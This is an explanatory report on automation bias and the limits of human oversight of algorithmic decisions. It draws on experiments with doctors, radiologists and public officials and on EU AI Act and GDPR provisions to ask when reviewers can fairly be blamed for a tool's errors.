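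Caseworkers may have escaped formal blame because these systems left them so little to decide. That could change as agencies put people back into the process. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told Michigan that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud. In its food-assistance programme, Michigan already holds a specialist responsible for every decision. This should protect claimants if the specialist has the time and information to disagree with the tool. If not, a caseworker will be held responsible for the next false finding.

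## Whether the person could have caught the error

Agencies that put caseworkers back into an automated process assume the caseworkers will notice when the software is wrong, and hospitals assume the same of radiologists. If people cannot do this reliably, someone who signs a wrong decision had less control over it than it appears, and blaming them may be unfair. In experiments, people miss many of a tool's mistakes, but the number depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and on who is checking.

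### What it takes to catch a mistake

A reviewer needs information that the tool lacks, enough time, the skill to recognise a mistake, the authority to override, and an employer who does not penalise overrides.

| What the reviewer needs | Brain-scan case | Overpayment case |
|---|---|---|
| Information the tool lacks | The patient's symptoms and earlier scans | Payslips, or a phone call to the warehouse |
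| Time | Enough to read the whole scan, not only the outlined area | Enough to open the wage records behind the total |
| Skill | Experience of thin bleeds and of the tool's usual mistakes | Knowledge of how the system matches employers to claimants |
| Authority to override | The radiologist's report stands, whatever the tool flagged | The officer can cancel the debt |
| No penalty for overriding | The hospital does not count disagreements against the radiologist | Cancelled debts do not count against the officer's target |

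The reviewer supplies the skill needed to catch an error, but the employer and the developer control most of the other conditions. If one condition is missing, the others can be useless. The benefits officer could have a whole afternoon and full authority to cancel the debt, but if the screen shows only the total, the officer can't see from it that the warehouse filed the same wages under two names. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a tool more often as its output becomes harder to check.

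Most experiments let participants disagree with the tool without penalty, so the results mainly reflect skill and attention. A radiologist with a long queue of scans might do worse than the participants, but might also take more care because the patients are real.

### Wrong advice from language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues reported an experiment with 46 doctors working in dermatology. The doctors used CORA, a language-model system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones.

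In 48 decisions, a doctor had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these decisions (64.6 per cent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers would seem well supported, so some doctors may have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. Still, in 15 of these cases a doctor checked the source, as a careful doctor should, thought it agreed with CORA, and gave up a correct answer. That does not fully fit the usual picture of a careless doctor who clicks "accept". A closer reading might have prevented some of those mistakes, but probably not all.

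Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

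Across all six cases, the doctors who received only correct recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores in those cases were about 23 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled.

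A hospital that expects its doctors to catch an AI system's errors may be asking them to correct something that is usually more accurate than they are. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Similarly, on the 192 questions that three doctors had rated, CORA alone was right about 88 per cent of the time, somewhat more often than the doctors were after seeing its answers.

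Some evidence from real consultations suggests that specialists form their own judgments when a chatbot assists them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' referrals before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely tell notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, so the specialists evidently had not copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. However, this comparison did not measure whether they would have noticed a wrong conclusion.

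### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

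| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society, and still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop in accuracy reflects both the harm from bad advice and the loss of the help that good advice gave. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably lose its users' trust. Even so, if four in five inexperienced radiologists would have made the same mistake, it is hard to call one of them unusually careless.

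A later mammography study suggests how this happens. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly gave no warning, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less. A radiologist in this position may not have looked long enough to form their own view, let alone weigh it against the AI's, and may not realise it.

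Experience protected radiologists better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where the AI raised false alarms about bulging arteries in the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers.

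With so few readers, this is weak evidence about how much experience a radiologist needs. But it makes sense that a skilled radiologist would resist a false alarm more easily than a false all-clear, because an alarm marks a specific spot to examine and dismiss, and an all-clear doesn't show them where to look. If so, it would be fairer to blame an experienced radiologist in the brain-scan case for accepting the harmless calcium deposit as a bleed than for missing a thin bleed that the tool also missed.

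Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, such as shading the part of an image that most influenced the result. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations between April 2022 and January 2023. According to Michigan Engineering, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased.

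The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations did not help the clinicians recover, even when the shading showed the model relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clue was on the screen, so in a narrow sense the clinicians could have caught the error. But a hospital could not fairly cite the shading as proof that its staff had what they needed unless it had also checked that clinicians could use it.

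### Officials who accept some advice and not other advice

The main public-sector experiments appear in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. The experiments tested for automation bias and for "selective adherence", the tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants in the Netherlands made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

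The 605 participants in the first study were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. They use the term more strictly than the clinical researchers do, because their definition requires people to trust a machine more than a person. An officer who believes a wrong prediction from either source would show no automation bias in this sense, but would still miss the error.

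The second study, with 904 people, repeated that result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in a third study, with 1,345 civil servants. That study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

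A reviewer who checks the AI's output for some people but accepts it unchecked for others has a weaker claim to have had no control. Suppose a benefits officer calls most claimants' employers before confirming a debt, but skips the call for claimants with foreign surnames. The officer evidently has the time, skill and authority to check, but uses them unequally. The agency may still share the blame if its tool selected those claimants unfairly.

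In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these would probably reject a recommendation that seemed odd to them, but they would be much less likely to reject one that contained the same mistake they had made. They would therefore miss the errors for which they most needed a second opinion.

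One of the most encouraging results comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect see a computer-generated risk score for the family. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account, which the score did not use. This fits the idea that reviewers do better when they have information of their own.

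Other public-sector evidence is less favourable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police officers believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges, by contrast, often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. The judges' power to override the algorithm did not ensure that they overrode the right recommendations.

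### Thirty-five errors with a signature

Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An officer reviews every recommendation and catches 15 of the errors, or 30 per cent. The other 35 go out with the officer's signature, so a person is on record as having approved each one.

This assumes that the officer never rejects a correct recommendation. If the officer also overrides 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones, that adds 19 errors.

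| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overridden | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 30% and makes no bad overrides | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Catches 30% and overrides 2% of the right ones | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The officer in the third row does more work than one who approves every recommendation, yet leaves more errors than there would be with no reviewer. The number of overrides is also a poor measure of review quality. In the table, the perfect reviewer and the random one each override 50 recommendations, so an agency has to check which overrides were right to tell them apart.

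An officer who catches 30 per cent of errors may have had a good chance of catching some and almost no chance of catching others. For example, 20 of 50 wrong recommendations might contain an obvious mistake, such as wages from a year before the claimant was born, while the other 30 look normal on the screen. If the officer catches 15 of the obvious mistakes and none of the others, blame seems reasonable for at most 5 of the 35 errors the officer signed. An investigator who has only the signatures might blame the officer for all 35.

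To judge the officer more fairly, an investigator could show the same file to ten of the officer's colleagues, with the same screen and time limit. If nine of them spot the mistake, the officer probably should have spotted it too. If only one does, the fault is more likely to lie in the screen, the time limit or the tool. The colleagues must not know that the file contains a mistake, because people look harder when they expect one. An English court might still find negligence even if most colleagues would have missed the mistake, because the *Bolam* test protects accepted practices rather than common mistakes.

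### What European law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

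These requirements cover much of what a reviewer needs. Neither article expressly requires that reviewers have enough time for each case, although "support" could include it, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse with flawed advice, so making reviewers aware that AI can err doesn't replace measuring whether they notice its mistakes.

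The rules do not apply yet. High-risk systems of the kind benefits agencies use were due to come under them on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this a few days before the deadline. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Medical devices belong to the later group, according to the National Law Review, so the brain-scan tool would have to comply eight months after the benefits system. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so Article 14 might not cover a European copy of Robodebt.

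The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies and makes no such distinction. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a law authorises, a contract requires or the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

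In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

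The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which had supposedly decided nothing. The ruling attaches legal duties to the party that controls the calculation. By analogy, a contractor that sells fraud scores to a benefits agency might be making the decision if officers nearly always follow its scores. The court did not say how often users must follow a score for it to count as a decision, and SCHUFA's case concerned contracts, not benefits.

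Both approaches have a weakness, which the 1,000 recommendations illustrate. If a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95 per cent of cases. So frequent agreement could mean either that the officer checks nothing or that the tool is good. An agency worried about Article 22 might encourage its officers to disagree more often, and so cause more bad overrides.

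### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Green's main criticism is that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. He argues that the policies reassure the public that a flawed tool is safe, and shift responsibility for its errors from the agency's leaders and suppliers to frontline staff.

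An agency can describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency may then blame its staff when a tool errs. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The three companies behind the system also blamed its users.

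Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Everyone who knew the error rate bears some blame, because it was a strong reason for any detective who knew it to look for other evidence, and for the chief not to rely on each detective to do so.

Supporters of human review can reply that these failures come from badly designed review. Green himself thinks some improvement is likely and mentions several promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Mock jurors also seem to be more lenient toward a doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's flag. However, the doctors who used CORA recorded their own answers first and still gave up about a third of the right ones when CORA was wrong.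 The Allegheny case suggests that independent information may matter more than the order of the steps. People may also check more carefully when they expect to have to explain their decision.

Green gives three reasons to doubt that better design will be enough. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it outperforms their staff, then expect the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the decision themselves. Oversight rules also lack a clear measure of success, because they require both an algorithm's consistency and a person's flexibility without specifying which should prevail when they conflict. Even perfect review cannot justify a tool that does the wrong job. In the overpayment case, the system searches only for claimants who received too much, so an officer who caught every false debt would still never see the case of a family underpaid because its award omitted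 a second child.

He therefore wants agencies to justify each tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval. This would take time and money, and could delay tools that would help people. But it need not conflict with better-designed review, because agencies would need good evidence to show that a design works. Airports already collect such evidence by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. A benefits agency could do the same with invented files that contain known errors, as long as no invented debt reached a real claimant. If its officers caught only 30 per cent of the double-counted wages, the agency would know before launch that it could not use their approval as its main safeguard.
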